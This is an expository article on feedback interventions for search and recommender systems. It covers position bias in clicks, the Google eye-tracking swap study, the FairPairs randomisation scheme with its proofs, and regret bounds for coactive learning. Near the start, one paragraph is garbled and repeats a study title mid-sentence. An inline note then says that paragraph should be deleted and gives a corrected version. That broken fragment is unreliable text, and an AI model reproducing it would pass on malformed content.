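# Feedback interventions: changing what users see so that their feedback teaches a learning system more

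## Why clicks mislead a learning system

A feedback intervention deliberately changes what users of a learning system see so that their responses are more useful for training it. In the standard example, a web search engine that would have listed result A above result B sometimes swaps them, records what people click in each case, and uses the comparison to improve its ranking. Researchers have worked on such changes since the mid-2000s, mostly for search engines and recommender systems. Each change may teach the system something, but it also gives someone a page that the system rates as slightly worse than the one it could have shown.

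Interventions are needed because a system that learns from clicks partly creates its own evidence. When a user types a query, the system scores its documents and lists them by score. The user clicks on something, or on nothing, and the system adjusts its scores in response. The next person with the same query gets a new ranking, which draws new clicks. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, describe the same cycle of recommending, collecting responses and retraining, and warn that it may make the recommendations worse. Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, point out that an algorithm that shows a different ranking will collect different training data.

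Clicks are a kind of implicit feedback, which is evidence of preference that a system draws from ordinary behaviour, such as clicks or edits, rather than from ratings. They are attractive because they are plentiful. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) noted that users rarely agree to give explicit feedback, while every query leaves a log entry with little overhead. Each entry records the query, the ranking the user saw, and the links the user clicked. The clicks depend on the query, as they should, but they also depend on the ranking. A link at rank 10,000 gets practically no clicks even if it is the most relevant document in the collection, because almost nobody scrolls that far.

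Position bias is the tendency to click a result because of its position rather than its relevance. Radlinski and Joachims (2006), in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, observed it on a search engine they had built for arXiv, an archive of academic papers. Users clicked the fifth result on only about 5% of queries, but they clicked the fiftieth result more often than that when it appeared in first or second place. The engine is unlikely to have ranked more relevant papers fiftieth than fifth, so position probably explains the difference.

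Ordinary logs cannot settle how large the bias is. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), a field experiment on *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026)

(The paragraph above broke off in error and should be deleted. It should read as follows.)

Ordinary logs are not enough to measure the size of position bias. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that, on a platform for short-term jobs, the chance of a user marking a listing as a favourite fell by about 10 percentage points between position 1 and position 16. But the platform had not randomised the order, so better listings may have been placed higher, and the study presents the figure only as a description. Measuring how much of such a fall is due to position requires changing the order of the items.

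### What people clicked when researchers reordered Google

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked students' eyes as they answered ten questions, starting from Google. In the first phase, 34 students saw Google's own ranking. They looked at the abstracts (title, snippet and address) of the top two results about equally often, but clicked the first far more. Google's first result may usually have been better, or the students may have trusted Google's order.

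A second phase, with 22 students, distinguished between these explanations. Some students saw the normal ranking, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw the top ten in reverse order. A proxy server between the browser and Google made the changes, and no student suspected anything when asked afterwards. Separate judges ranked the abstracts by how promising they looked.

Radlinski and Joachims reprint the click counts for the top two results in columns headed d1 and d2, but their caption leaves it unclear whether d1 is the result Google ranked first or the one shown first. Joachims, Granka and colleagues specify in their longer 2007 account of the study, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, that the counts are for the top two *presented* links. In the swapped condition, the first column therefore holds the result Google ranked second.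 The judgments fit this reading, since the judges more often preferred the upper result on normal pages and the lower one on swapped pages.

| Condition | Result the judges preferred | Pages | Clicks on upper result | Clicks on lower result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Upper | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Normal | Lower | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| Swapped | Upper | 28 | 16 | 2 |
| Swapped | Lower | 36 | 12 | 9 |

The table leaves out pages where the judges rated the two results equal. A page counts in both columns if the student clicked both results.

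In the first row, the better result was on top, and students clicked it 20 times out of 36, compared with twice for the result below. In the second and fourth rows, the worse result was on top and still got more clicks. Relevance did affect what students clicked. Across the two conditions combined, they clicked the lower result on 23% of pages when it was the better one and on 6% when it was the worse one.

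In the normal condition, when Google's second result is better than its first, it may be only slightly better, and then clicking the first is not much of a mistake. The swapped condition addresses this objection by moving the result Google ranked first into second place, where its advantage should be of the usual size. Students still favoured the top result. On swapped pages where they clicked exactly one of the two, they chose the better result in 15 of 16 cases when it was on top, but in only 7 of 17 when it was below (p = 0.003).

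These numbers are small, and the pages come from fewer than 22 students at one university, all using one search engine. Each student contributed several pages, so the pages are not fully independent. The cause is also less certain than the effect. In 2005 the researchers concluded that users trust the search engine, but by 2007 Joachims and colleagues claimed only that position influences clicks, and offered trust as a conjecture.

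Position bias is probably more than a failure to notice lower results, since the students looked at the first two results about equally and still favoured the upper one. Many later simulations nevertheless model it only as a failure to notice. For instance, *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) sets the chance that a user observes the result at rank $r$ to $(1/r)^\eta$. In the standard case, $\eta = 1$, so users see the second result half as often as the first.

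When the ten results were shown in reverse order, students went further down the page, and the average rank of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03. Judges also ranked the results they clicked lower than those clicked on normal pages. A click therefore depends on the other results on the page too, and a click on the least bad of ten poor results looks the same in a log as a click on an excellent one.

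### Reading a click as a preference over what the user skipped

The common fix is to treat a click as a comparison rather than a mark of quality. In 2002, Joachims proposed inferring that a user prefers a clicked result to every unclicked result above it. Someone who clicks the results at ranks 1, 3 and 7 is taken to prefer the third to the second, and the seventh to the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. The rule assumes that people read from the top, and the eye tracking broadly supports this. Before clicking the third result, students had looked at the second in 83% of cases and at the first in 74%.

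These preferences are fairly good individually, and human judges agreed with about four in five of them. But as a set they have a serious flaw, which a list of three results can show.

Suppose the engine shows results A, B and C in that order, and each of 100 users clicks once. Ninety click A, six click B and four click C. The clicks on A produce no preferences, because nothing is ranked above A. The clicks on B produce six preferences for B over A. The clicks on C produce four for C over A and four for C over B. The order A, B, C violates all 14 preferences. The order C, B, A satisfies them all, but it puts A last even though 90 of the 100 users wanted it.

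The numbers are invented, but the result does not depend on them. The rule can only produce preferences for a lower result over a higher one, so every preference opposes the shown order, and reversing the list satisfies them all. This happens even when each preference is accurate, because users who are content with the top result have no way to show it. Another round of learning does not help either. If the engine now shows C, B, A, users who want A will skip two results to reach it, and their clicks will push the ranking back again.

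Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Query Chains*, call the reversed ranking a "trivial and undesirable solution" and prevent it by adding a constraint by hand. The learner must give each result credit for its place in the original ranking, with at least a fixed minimum for each step up. Enough clicks can still lift a document past its neighbours, but the learner cannot reverse the whole list. On the Cornell University library's search engine, they merged results from the old and learned rankings into one list. Users favoured the learned ranking on 392 queries and the old one on 239, with no difference on 579. In simulations with the same kind of constraint, users' extra trust in the top results did no lasting harm to learning.

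So biased clicks are still quite useful, but the constraint cannot supply the missing evidence. It assumes that the original ranking is roughly right, and somebody has to choose how strong to make that assumption. Another way to read clicks is to infer that a user prefers a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it, but this does not escape the problem either, because those preferences always confirm the shown order. Joachims and colleagues calculated that a user who blindly clicked the first link every time would make this rule look 62.4% accurate.

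### Changing the display instead

The alternative is to collect better data in the first place, which requires distinguishing between two rankings. The learned order is the ranking the model currently scores as best, and the shown order is the ranking the user sees. They are normally the same, but a perturbation, a small random change to what the system would otherwise have shown, makes them differ.

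To compare the top two results in that learned order, A and B, the engine shows each user either A above B or B above A, with equal probability. It then compares how often users click B when B is the lower of the two with how often they click A when A is the lower. Because both results are judged in the lower position, a difference in clicks suggests a difference in relevance. FairPairs, a scheme Radlinski and Joachims introduced in 2006, extends this comparison to neighbouring pairs down the page.

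The Google counts show why it helps to compare results in the same position. When the lower result was better, students still clicked the upper one more often, on 34% of pages against 23%, so comparing the two results on a page would favor the worse one. Comparing clicks in the lower position alone gives the right answer, because students clicked the result there on 23% of pages when it was better and 6% when it was worse.

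Swaps can also measure position bias. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) describes how a search engine can swap the first result with the one at some rank k at random, then compare the clicks that the same results get in each place. Their relevance stays fixed, so the difference in clicks is due to position. According to *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016), an engine needs to do this on only a small part of its traffic, and can then correct for the bias in data from unaltered rankings.

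Perturbation is a mild form of exploration, which means showing something other than the current best guess in order to learn. Swapping the top two results reveals nothing about the fiftieth. To learn about that one, a search engine must at some point put it where people will look. Feedback interventions need not be random, either. In *Shaping Feedback Data in Recommender Systems with Interventions Based on Information Foraging*, Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2019) change the interface to get more and better feedback, and argue that the field has neglected this approach by focusing on learning algorithms. In a 2022 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, *Learning from Preference Feedback in Combinatorial Action Spaces*, Joachims spoke of "information-acquisition interventions" that remove bias while the data are being collected, instead of correcting for it afterwards.

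An A/B test also varies what people see, but its purpose is to help a company choose between two finished systems. It splits users between the systems and compares the groups' outcomes, which doesn't show which of two documents should rank higher for a given query. A feedback intervention compares items within one system's output and uses the results to train that system. The Google study was not a feedback intervention, because it swapped results to measure how people behave and trained nothing on the outcome.

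Asking users for ratings would avoid the guesswork about clicks, but few people will supply them, and those who do use the scale differently. Radlinski and Joachims give the example of film ratings, where three stars can mean different things to different people. An intervention requires no extra work from users, who search as they always do, usually without knowing that anything has changed, but the page they see is of lower quality.

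A large change to what users see can make the results considerably less useful to them. Joachims and colleagues found that reversing Google's top ten results cut the average number of clicks per query from 0.80 to 0.64. Swapping only the top two seems to have done much less harm. Students clicked at least one of them on 47% of normal pages and 44% of swapped pages, a difference well within chance for samples of this size. But clicks are a crude measure of whether people found what they wanted, and this count misses the harm to a student who clicks the worse result because it is listed first.

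## Proofs that random swaps cancel position bias

Showing people a slightly worse page is worthwhile only if their clicks then reveal which results are more relevant. Radlinski and Joachims proved that the random swaps in FairPairs achieve this, given two assumptions about how people click. The scheme follows the same steps for every query:

1. The engine takes the results in their learned order, $d_1, d_2, d_3, \ldots$
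2. It chooses one of two pairings at random, with equal probability. The odd pairing groups the results as $(d_1, d_2), (d_3, d_4), \ldots$ The even pairing leaves $d_1$ alone and groups the rest as $(d_2, d_3), (d_4, d_5), \ldots$
3. It swaps the two results in each pair with probability one half, independently of the other pairs.
4. It shows the list and records what the user clicks.
5. It counts each click on the lower result of a pair as a vote for that result over the one above it.

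A result belongs to at most one pair, so it never moves more than one rank from its original place. The top result moves down on only a quarter of queries, because the engine has to both choose the odd pairing and swap the first pair.

Without the even pairing, the engine would never compare the second result with the third. Two results can be neighbours on the page without forming a pair. Under the odd pairing, $d_3$ may appear just below $d_2$, but $d_2$ never appears just below $d_3$. A click on $d_3$ therefore doesn't count as a vote against $d_2$, because the engine can't collect the matching votes in the other direction.

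Radlinski and Joachims count clicks on the lower result because someone who clicks it has probably seen both results. Eye tracking had shown that users are more likely to look at the result just above the one they click than at the one just below it. Clicks on the upper result seem to have most of the same properties, but the proofs do not use them.

### An example with invented click rates

Suppose the engine ranks A just above B, although B is more relevant. The invented numbers below cover 1,000 queries on which A and B form a pair. The random swaps happen to produce each order 500 times.

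| Shown order | Queries | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 500 | 200 | 60 |
| B above A | 500 | 40 | 250 |

An engine that always showed A above B would collect 400 clicks on A and 120 on B from 1,000 queries, so it would rate A higher. FairPairs compares their votes in the lower position, where B has 60 and A has 40, so it correctly favours B.

The comparison discards a lot of data. Users clicked 550 times, but only 100 of those clicks counted as votes. The engine also needs about 2,000 queries to show the pair 1,000 times, because it uses the other pairing on the rest. Still, if users click independently at these rates, B will be ahead after 1,000 displays about 98% of the time.

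### What the proof assumes about users

Suppose $d_{top}$ is immediately above $d_{bot}$ on a page, with the documents $\mathbf{d}_\uparrow$ above this pair and $\mathbf{d}_\downarrow$ below it. The symbol $r$ with the same subscripts denotes their relevance. The chance that a user clicks $d_{bot}$ may depend on everything on the page.

Under the document identity assumption, it depends on the documents only through their relevance:

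$$P(d_{bot} \mid \mathbf{d}_\uparrow, (d_{top}, d_{bot}), \mathbf{d}_\downarrow) = P(d_{bot} \mid \mathbf{r}_\uparrow, (r_{top}, r_{bot}), \mathbf{r}_\downarrow)$$

In other words, users want any sufficiently relevant document, and two equally relevant documents would get the same number of clicks in the same position. If the rest of the page stays fixed, we can shorten the right-hand side to $g(r_{top}, r_{bot})$, the chance of a click on the lower result given the relevance of both.

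The other assumption compares two quantities. Take two documents with relevance $r_1 > r_2$. The item relevance score is the number of extra clicks, per display, that the lower position gets when it holds the better document:

$$\delta^{rel}_{12} = g(r_{top}, r_1) - g(r_{top}, r_2)$$

The ignored relevance score is the change in clicks on the lower result when the better document is placed *above* it:

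$$\delta^{ign}_{12} = g(r_1, r_{bot}) - g(r_2, r_{bot})$$

Under the relevance score assumption, $\delta^{rel}_{12} > \delta^{ign}_{12}$, which means that a document's own relevance raises its clicks by more than the relevance of the document above it does.

This does not always hold. A good result should draw clicks away from the one below it and make the ignored relevance score negative, but a bad result can also make people give up before they reach the next one, which pushes the score up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of users read on after a good upper result and only 20% after a bad one. Those who read on click a good result 40% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. The good result then gets clicks from 8% of users when it is below the bad one, while the bad result gets clicks from 12% when it is below the good one, so FairPairs would favour the bad result.

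So the assumption can fail, and whether it does has to be measured. On their arXiv search engine, Radlinski and Joachims found that the ignored relevance score was slightly positive but much smaller than the item relevance score.

Several standard models of clicking satisfy the assumption. In the simplest, the chance of a click is the chance that the user looks at a position multiplied by the relevance of the document there. The document above has no influence, so the ignored relevance score is zero. In the cascade model, users read from the top and stop at the first result they click, so a better upper result always reduces clicks on the lower one. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, perturbed the rankings of a major search engine and found that the cascade model best explained position bias at the early ranks. FairPairs works under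 either model, so using it does not require knowing which is right.

### Theorem 1: the better result wins from the lower position

Let $P_{ij}$ be the chance that a user clicks $d_i$ when $d_j$ is the result just above it in the same pair, averaged over everything else that may be on the page. Theorem 1 is that

$$r_i > r_j \iff P_{ij} > P_{ji}$$

provided that the two assumptions hold and that the rest of the page varies in the same way whichever of the two results is on top.

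To prove it, suppose that $r_i > r_j$ and hold the rest of the page fixed. Imagine a third page on which both positions contain a document of relevance $r_j$. Adding and subtracting the click rate on that page gives

$$g(r_j, r_i) - g(r_i, r_j) = \big[g(r_j, r_i) - g(r_j, r_j)\big] - \big[g(r_i, r_j) - g(r_j, r_j)\big]$$

In the first bracket, only the lower document changes, from relevance $r_j$ to $r_i$, so the bracket is an item relevance score. In the second, only the upper document changes, so the bracket is an ignored relevance score. Their difference is $\delta^{rel}_{ij} - \delta^{ign}_{ij}$, which is positive by assumption for every version of the rest of the page. Each version is equally common in both orders, so the average difference is also positive and $P_{ij} > P_{ji}$.

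Conversely, if $P_{ij} > P_{ji}$, then $r_i > r_j$. If $r_j$ were larger, the same argument with $i$ and $j$ exchanged would give $P_{ji} > P_{ij}$. If $r_i$ and $r_j$ were equal, $P_{ij}$ and $P_{ji}$ would be equal too, because equally relevant documents get equal click rates in the same position.

Position bias never enters the calculation, because both click rates come from the same position. In the cascade model, for example, let $s$ be the chance that a user gets as far as the pair, and let relevance be the chance that someone who looks at a result clicks it. The lower result's click rate is then $g(r_{top}, r_{bot}) = s(1 - r_{top})\,r_{bot}$, and the difference between the two orders is

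$$s(1 - r_j)\,r_i - s(1 - r_i)\,r_j = s(r_i - r_j)$$

The lower the pair is on the page, the smaller $s$ becomes. The sign of the difference stays correct, but the engine needs more data to detect it. If nobody reads that far, both click rates are zero and the engine learns nothing from the swap.

The proof also works under a slightly weaker assumption than the one stated. Because it averages over the rest of the page, the item relevance score only has to exceed the ignored relevance score on average for a given pair, not on every page. This weaker assumption is somewhat easier to believe, but the arXiv measurement averaged over many different pairs, so it cannot rule out exceptions among them.

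### Theorem 2: enough votes recover the ideal ranking

Theorem 1 concerns true click rates, while an engine has only a finite number of clicks. Theorem 2 covers what a learner can do with them. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times the engine has shown $d_j$ just above $d_i$ as a pair, and let $p_{ij}$ be the fraction of those times that users clicked $d_i$. The votes for $d_i$ over $d_j$ then number $n_{ij}p_{ij}$. Let $\epsilon$ be half the smallest gap between $P_{ij}$ and $P_{ji}$ for any pair of documents. Radlinski and Joachims assume that no two documents are equally relevant and that, for every pair:

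- the engine has shown the two orders almost equally often, so that $|1 - n_{ji}/n_{ij}| < \epsilon$
- the measured click rates are close to the true ones, so that $|p_{ij} - P_{ij}| < \epsilon/2$

If the learner can represent a ranking $f^*$ that puts all the documents in order of relevance, it will return $f^*$ when it minimises the number of contradicted votes.

Suppose instead that it returned some other ranking, $f$. The two rankings must disagree about at least one pair, and we can call the more relevant document in that pair $d_i$. The ideal ranking puts $d_i$ first and contradicts the $n_{ji}p_{ji}$ votes for $d_j$. The other ranking puts $d_j$ first and contradicts the $n_{ij}p_{ij}$ votes for $d_i$. The true click rates differ by at least $2\epsilon$ and each measured rate is off by less than $\epsilon/2$, so $p_{ij} - p_{ji} > \epsilon$. The balance condition means that $n_{ji}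 < (1 + \epsilon)n_{ij}$. Therefore

$$n_{ij}p_{ij} - n_{ji}p_{ji} \;\geq\; n_{ij}\big[(p_{ij} - p_{ji}) - \epsilon p_{ji}\big] \;>\; n_{ij}\,\epsilon(1 - p_{ji}) \;\geq\; 0$$

So $f$ contradicts more votes than $f^*$ on every pair where they disagree and the same number where they agree, which means $f$ cannot be the ranking with the fewest contradictions. Preferences from unswapped pages don't guarantee this, because a learner trained on them tends to reverse whatever order it showed.

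The conditions are sufficient, but much stricter than an engine needs in practice. With the invented rates above, B gets clicks on 12% of its displays in the lower position and A on 8%. If no other pair is closer, $\epsilon$ is 0.02, and the engine must show the two orders equally often to within 2%. An engine that chooses the order by fair coin toss needs about 38,000 displays of the pair for a 95% chance of achieving that, although 1,000 displays were enough to rank the pair correctly 98% of the time. Much of the excess comes from comparing total votes, since an engine that compared click rates would not need to balance the two orders.

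The closest pair of documents in the collection determines $\epsilon$, so two nearly identical documents can make the requirement enormous. But ranking those two in the wrong order would barely affect users.

### Where the assumptions can fail

Users decide what to click from the title, snippet and address, before they see the document. When the engine swaps a pair of results, a misleading snippet moves with its document, so the swap cannot cancel the snippet's effect. *Beyond position bias* (2010) reports substantial evidence from Google that users favour results with more attractive titles.

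Clarke, Agichtein and colleagues (2007) show in *The Influence of Caption Features on Clickthrough Patterns in Web Search* that a search result can get more clicks than the one above it without being more relevant. In logs from Microsoft's Windows Live search engine, they found 355 neighbouring pairs where the lower result got more clicks and assessors had judged both pages. The lower page was more relevant in only 33.5% of these pairs, the two were equally relevant in 37.7%, and the upper page was more relevant in 28.7%. Missing snippets, missing query words and complicated addresses seemed to put users off.

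FairPairs would probably have got that last 28.7% wrong, since the less relevant page already got more clicks despite being ranked lower. But Clarke and colleagues chose these pairs because users preferred the lower result, so the figure is not an error rate for search results in general. Radlinski and Joachims accept that the engine must write snippets whose quality does not vary systematically between documents. They suggest it could instead consider how long users stay on a page after clicking.

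Familiar documents cause the opposite error, because a user who already knows a relevant document may skip it, and it then gets too few votes. Radlinski and Joachims argue that this is unlikely to be a serious problem for web search, since people often revisit web pages, but they concede that it may be one for specialised collections. Their own arXiv search engine may be such a case, since researchers may well skip the papers they know best.

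Theorem 1 also requires the rest of the page to vary independently of the swap. FairPairs ensures this by making a separate random choice for each pair. Suppose that an engine instead used a single coin toss to swap every pair or none. The results are A, B, C and D, with A much better than B and C slightly better than D. Suppose also that 90% of users reach the second pair when A is first, but only 60% when B is first. Users who reach that pair click its lower result 30% of the time if it is C and 25% if it is D. D is in the lower position only when A is first, so 22.5% of users click it there. C is there only when B is first, so only 18% click it, even though it is the better result. With separate coin tosses, an average of 75% of users reach the pair in either order, and C gets more clicks than D in the lower position, 22.5% to 18.75%. An engine could recreate the problem by changing another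 part of the page in response to the swap, for example by adding a summary of whichever result comes first.

Another difficulty is that a document's relevance may differ between people who type the same query. Srikant, Basu and colleagues (2010), in *User Browsing Models*, give the example of people who search for a camera model, some to buy it and others only to read about it. They tested this on sponsored search results, using searches in which the user had clicked something further down and so had probably looked at the results above. Relative to what its average relevance predicted, a result drew 2.69 times as many clicks when the user had also clicked something above it as when they had not. Relevance therefore varied a great deal between searches with the same query.

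FairPairs can still measure which result gets more clicks across all users, but an ideal ranking may not exist. Some of the simulated users in *Investigating the Robustness of Counterfactual Learning to Rank Models* (2024) compare neighbouring results before they click. Suppose users click the lower result only if they prefer it to the upper one, and a third prefer A to B to C, a third prefer B to C to A, and a third prefer C to A to B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Every ranking contradicts at least one of these majorities, and Theorem 2 does not apply.

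### Results that never appear as a pair

Theorem 2 requires votes on every pair of documents, but FairPairs compares only neighbours in the learned order, which for ten results means 9 of the 45 pairs. Radlinski and Joachims note that far fewer comparisons may be enough if relevance is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. In that case, if the votes confirm the order of all nine neighbouring pairs, the order of all ten results follows.

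Votes from swapping neighbouring results often do not settle the full order. Suppose the learned order is A, B, C and the votes favour B over both A and C. B should then come first, but there are no votes between A and C. If the engine learns from these votes and moves B to the top, A and C become neighbours, and the next round of swaps can compare them. The comparisons the engine can collect therefore depend on what it has already learned. For this reason, Radlinski and Joachims treat data collection as part of the learning process, and the display of results as an experiment that the engine can design.

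This still leaves some documents ranked too low for anyone to see. Radlinski and Joachims propose occasionally inserting random documents into the results, which would eventually produce votes on every pair if users have some chance of looking at every rank. They expected more efficient strategies to exist, and later developed one (Radlinski and Joachims, 2007) that chooses rankings by how informative the clicks are likely to be. On a standard collection of web pages and on synthetic data, it substantially outperformed both random exploration and learning from whatever users happened to click.

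Another way to compare documents that never appear together is to estimate the effect of each position and correct for it. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows when click data allow this, assuming that the chance of a click is the chance that a user looks at the position multiplied by the document's relevance. Two positions are linked if the same document has appeared in both. A learner can recover relevance, up to a common scale, if and only if these links connect all the positions.

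FairPairs links every position to the next by using both pairings. With the odd pairing alone, positions 1 and 2 would have no link to 3 and 4. A learner could then double its relevance estimates for the documents in positions 3 and 4, halve its estimates of how often people look there, and predict the same clicks. It therefore could not tell whether the third result was better than the second.

These estimates depend on an accurate model of clicking. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, simulated a million user sessions and fitted models that add a score for position to a score for relevance. When the models represented relevance too simply, their estimates of position bias were wrong even if every ranking was completely random, and the estimates got worse as the rankings became less random. FairPairs avoids this risk because it doesn't estimate the effect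 of position, but it can compare only results it has shown as a pair.

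## Proofs about learning from users' corrections

FairPairs treats a click as a vote between two neighbouring results. A system can also treat a user's clicks as a correction of the whole page. If a search engine shows the ranking A, B, C, D and the user clicks B and D, the user would probably have preferred B, D, A, C, though that may not be the best possible ranking.

Coactive learning is a model of learning from such corrections. The system shows an object, and the user's actions reveal a somewhat better one. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) applies the model to rankings, to film recommendation, where a user may ignore the recommended film and rent another, and to machine translation, where a user may correct some of the sentences. People's edits to a language model's drafts fit the same pattern.

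In basic coactive learning, the system always shows users the object it currently rates best, so there is no intervention. The proofs therefore help to show when a system can learn from users without altering what it would otherwise show them.

### The model

In each round $t$ of learning, the system receives a context $x_t$, such as a query, and shows an object $y_t$, such as a ranking. The user's behaviour then reveals an improved object $\bar{y}_t$, and the system updates before the next round.

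The utility $U(x, y)$ is a number for how good object $y$ is for the user in context $x$. The system never observes it. If $y_t^*$ is the best possible object in round $t$, the regret over $T$ rounds is the average utility that users miss:

$$REG_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U(x_t, y_t^*) - U(x_t, y_t)\big)$$

Regret compares the system's choice with the best possible object, but the user does not have to find that object. Shivaswamy and Joachims describe a user who looks through a limited set of alternatives, perhaps by browsing or rewording the query, and picks the best of them.

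In coactive learning, the system learns only that one object is better than another, which is less information than many theories of online learning assume. In a bandit problem, the system learns how much the option it chose was worth, and in learning from expert advice, it learns what every option would have been worth. Dueling bandits also learn from comparisons, but the system chooses both objects, while in coactive learning the user supplies the second.

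### How good a correction has to be

A tiny improvement tells the system little, so the theory needs a measure of how much a correction helps. Feedback is strictly α-informative if the user always closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the shown object and the best one, where $\alpha$ is above 0 and at most 1:

$$U(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - U(x_t, y_t) \geq \alpha\big(U(x_t, y_t^*) - U(x_t, y_t)\big)$$

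Suppose the shown ranking has a utility of 4 and the best one has a utility of 10. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the user's clicks must reveal a ranking with a utility of at least 7.

Real users will sometimes fall short. A slack term, $\xi_t$, measures by how much:

$$U(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - U(x_t, y_t) = \alpha\big(U(x_t, y_t^*) - U(x_t, y_t)\big) - \xi_t$$

If the user reveals a ranking with a utility of 5, the improvement is 1 instead of the required 3, so the slack is the shortfall of 2. If the revealed ranking has a utility of 3, which is worse than the one shown, the slack is 4. A correction that exceeds the requirement has negative slack and can offset a poor one. *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) defines slack this way, but the 2012 version did not allow negative slack.

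Any user behaviour satisfies this equation for some value of the slack, so the equation alone places no restriction on how users behave. The important quantity is the average slack. For users who behave unpredictably, an expected version applies the same equation to the average correction a user would make in response to a given object.

### The preference perceptron

The basic algorithm assumes that utility is linear:

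$$U(x, y) = w_*^\top \phi(x, y)$$

Here $\phi(x, y)$ is a vector of numerical features that the system can compute, and $w_*$ is the vector of true weights, which the system does not have access to. The length of the feature vector, $\lVert\phi(x, y)\rVert$, is at most some number $R$.

For web search, Shivaswamy and Joachims build the features of a ranking from those of its top five pages. If $x_{y_i}$ denotes the features of the page in position $i$, then

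$$\phi(q, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{x_{y_i}}{\log(i+1)}$$

The division gives higher positions more influence. The engine can find the ranking with the highest score just by scoring each page separately and sorting the pages by their scores.

The preference perceptron starts with all its weights at zero and repeats these steps:

1. Show the object $y_t$ with the highest score $w_t^\top\phi(x_t, y)$.
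2. Observe the improved object $\bar{y}_t$.
3. Add the features of the improved object to the weights and subtract those of the shown one: $w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - \phi(x_t, y_t)$.

If a user's click moves page B from second place to first, ahead of A, the update adds $\left(\frac{1}{\log 2} - \frac{1}{\log 3}\right)(x_B - x_A)$ to the weights. This raises the weights of features that B has more of and lowers the weights of features that A has more of. The standard perceptron, a much older classification algorithm, makes a similar update but requires the correct answer, whereas the preference perceptron requires only a better ranking than the one it showed. It also doesn't require the value of $\alpha$.

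### Why regret falls

The main theorem, which first appeared in Shivaswamy and Joachims (2011), in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback*, limits the regret of the preference perceptron:

$$REG_T \leq \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2R\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

The first term is the average slack divided by $\alpha$. The second shrinks as the rounds go by, whatever users do.

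The proof measures the weights in two ways. Let $\Delta_t = \phi(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - \phi(x_t, y_t)$ be the update in round $t$. The squared length of the weights changes as follows:

$$\lVert w_{t+1}\rVert^2 = \lVert w_t\rVert^2 + 2w_t^\top\Delta_t + \lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2$$

**The next step depends on the system showing its highest-scoring object.** Since $y_t$ maximises the current score, the improved object cannot score higher, so $w_t^\top\Delta_t \leq 0$ and we can drop the middle term. The last term is at most $4R^2$ because neither feature vector is longer than $R$, so after $T$ rounds $\lVert w_{T+1}\rVert \leq 2R\sqrt{T}$.

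The other measurement compares the learned weights with the true ones. The weights are the sum of all the updates, and $w_*^\top\Delta_t$ is the true improvement in round $t$, so

$$w_*^\top w_{T+1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U(x_t, \bar{y}_t) - U(x_t, y_t)\big)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left-hand side is at most $\lVert w_*\rVert\,\lVert w_{T+1}\rVert$, which is at most $2R\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt{T}$. Users' corrections therefore cannot add up to more than this. Replacing each improvement with its definition in terms of $\alpha$ and slack gives

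$$\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U(x_t, y_t^*) - U(x_t, y_t)\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \leq 2R\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt{T}$$

Moving the slack to the right-hand side and dividing by $\alpha T$ completes the proof. With expected feedback, the same argument bounds the expected regret. The marked step needs a different argument if the system sometimes shows a lower-scoring object, as the perturbed perceptron does.

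For example, when $R$ and $\lVert w_*\rVert$ are both 1, $\alpha = 0.5$ and there is no slack, average regret is at most 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000. With weaker corrections ($\alpha = 0.1$), the bound does not fall below 2 until after round 100, and average regret cannot exceed 2 anyway because no two objects differ in utility by more than that.

The bound holds even if every query is new, and it does not depend on the number of possible rankings. The learner can have low regret without learning the true weights, since different weights can produce the same choices.

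In simulations with a public Yahoo dataset of queries and rated pages, Shivaswamy and Joachims found that regret fell towards zero when users gave strictly α-informative feedback. Learning was slower with $\alpha = 0.1$ than with $\alpha = 1$, but by much less than a factor of ten, because the simulated users often gave better corrections than $\alpha$ required. The researchers also tested a dueling bandit, which tries random changes to its weights and moves towards those that users prefer. The bandit took about 28,000 rounds to reach the regret that the preference perceptron reached in fewer than 100, even though the researchers had chosen the bandit's settings in hindsight. The simulated users had no position bias, which made conditions favourable for learning from corrections.

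### How much better an algorithm could do

Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved that no coactive algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general. Their proof uses $T$ contexts, each with its own feature and two possible objects. Whichever object the algorithm shows, the other is better by $2/\sqrt{T}$. The user always reveals the better object, but this doesn't help the algorithm with the next context, which depends on a different feature. Average regret is therefore $2/\sqrt{T}$. In this case $R$, $\lVert w_*\rVert$ and $\alpha$ are all 1, so the upper bound is also $2/\sqrt{T}$.

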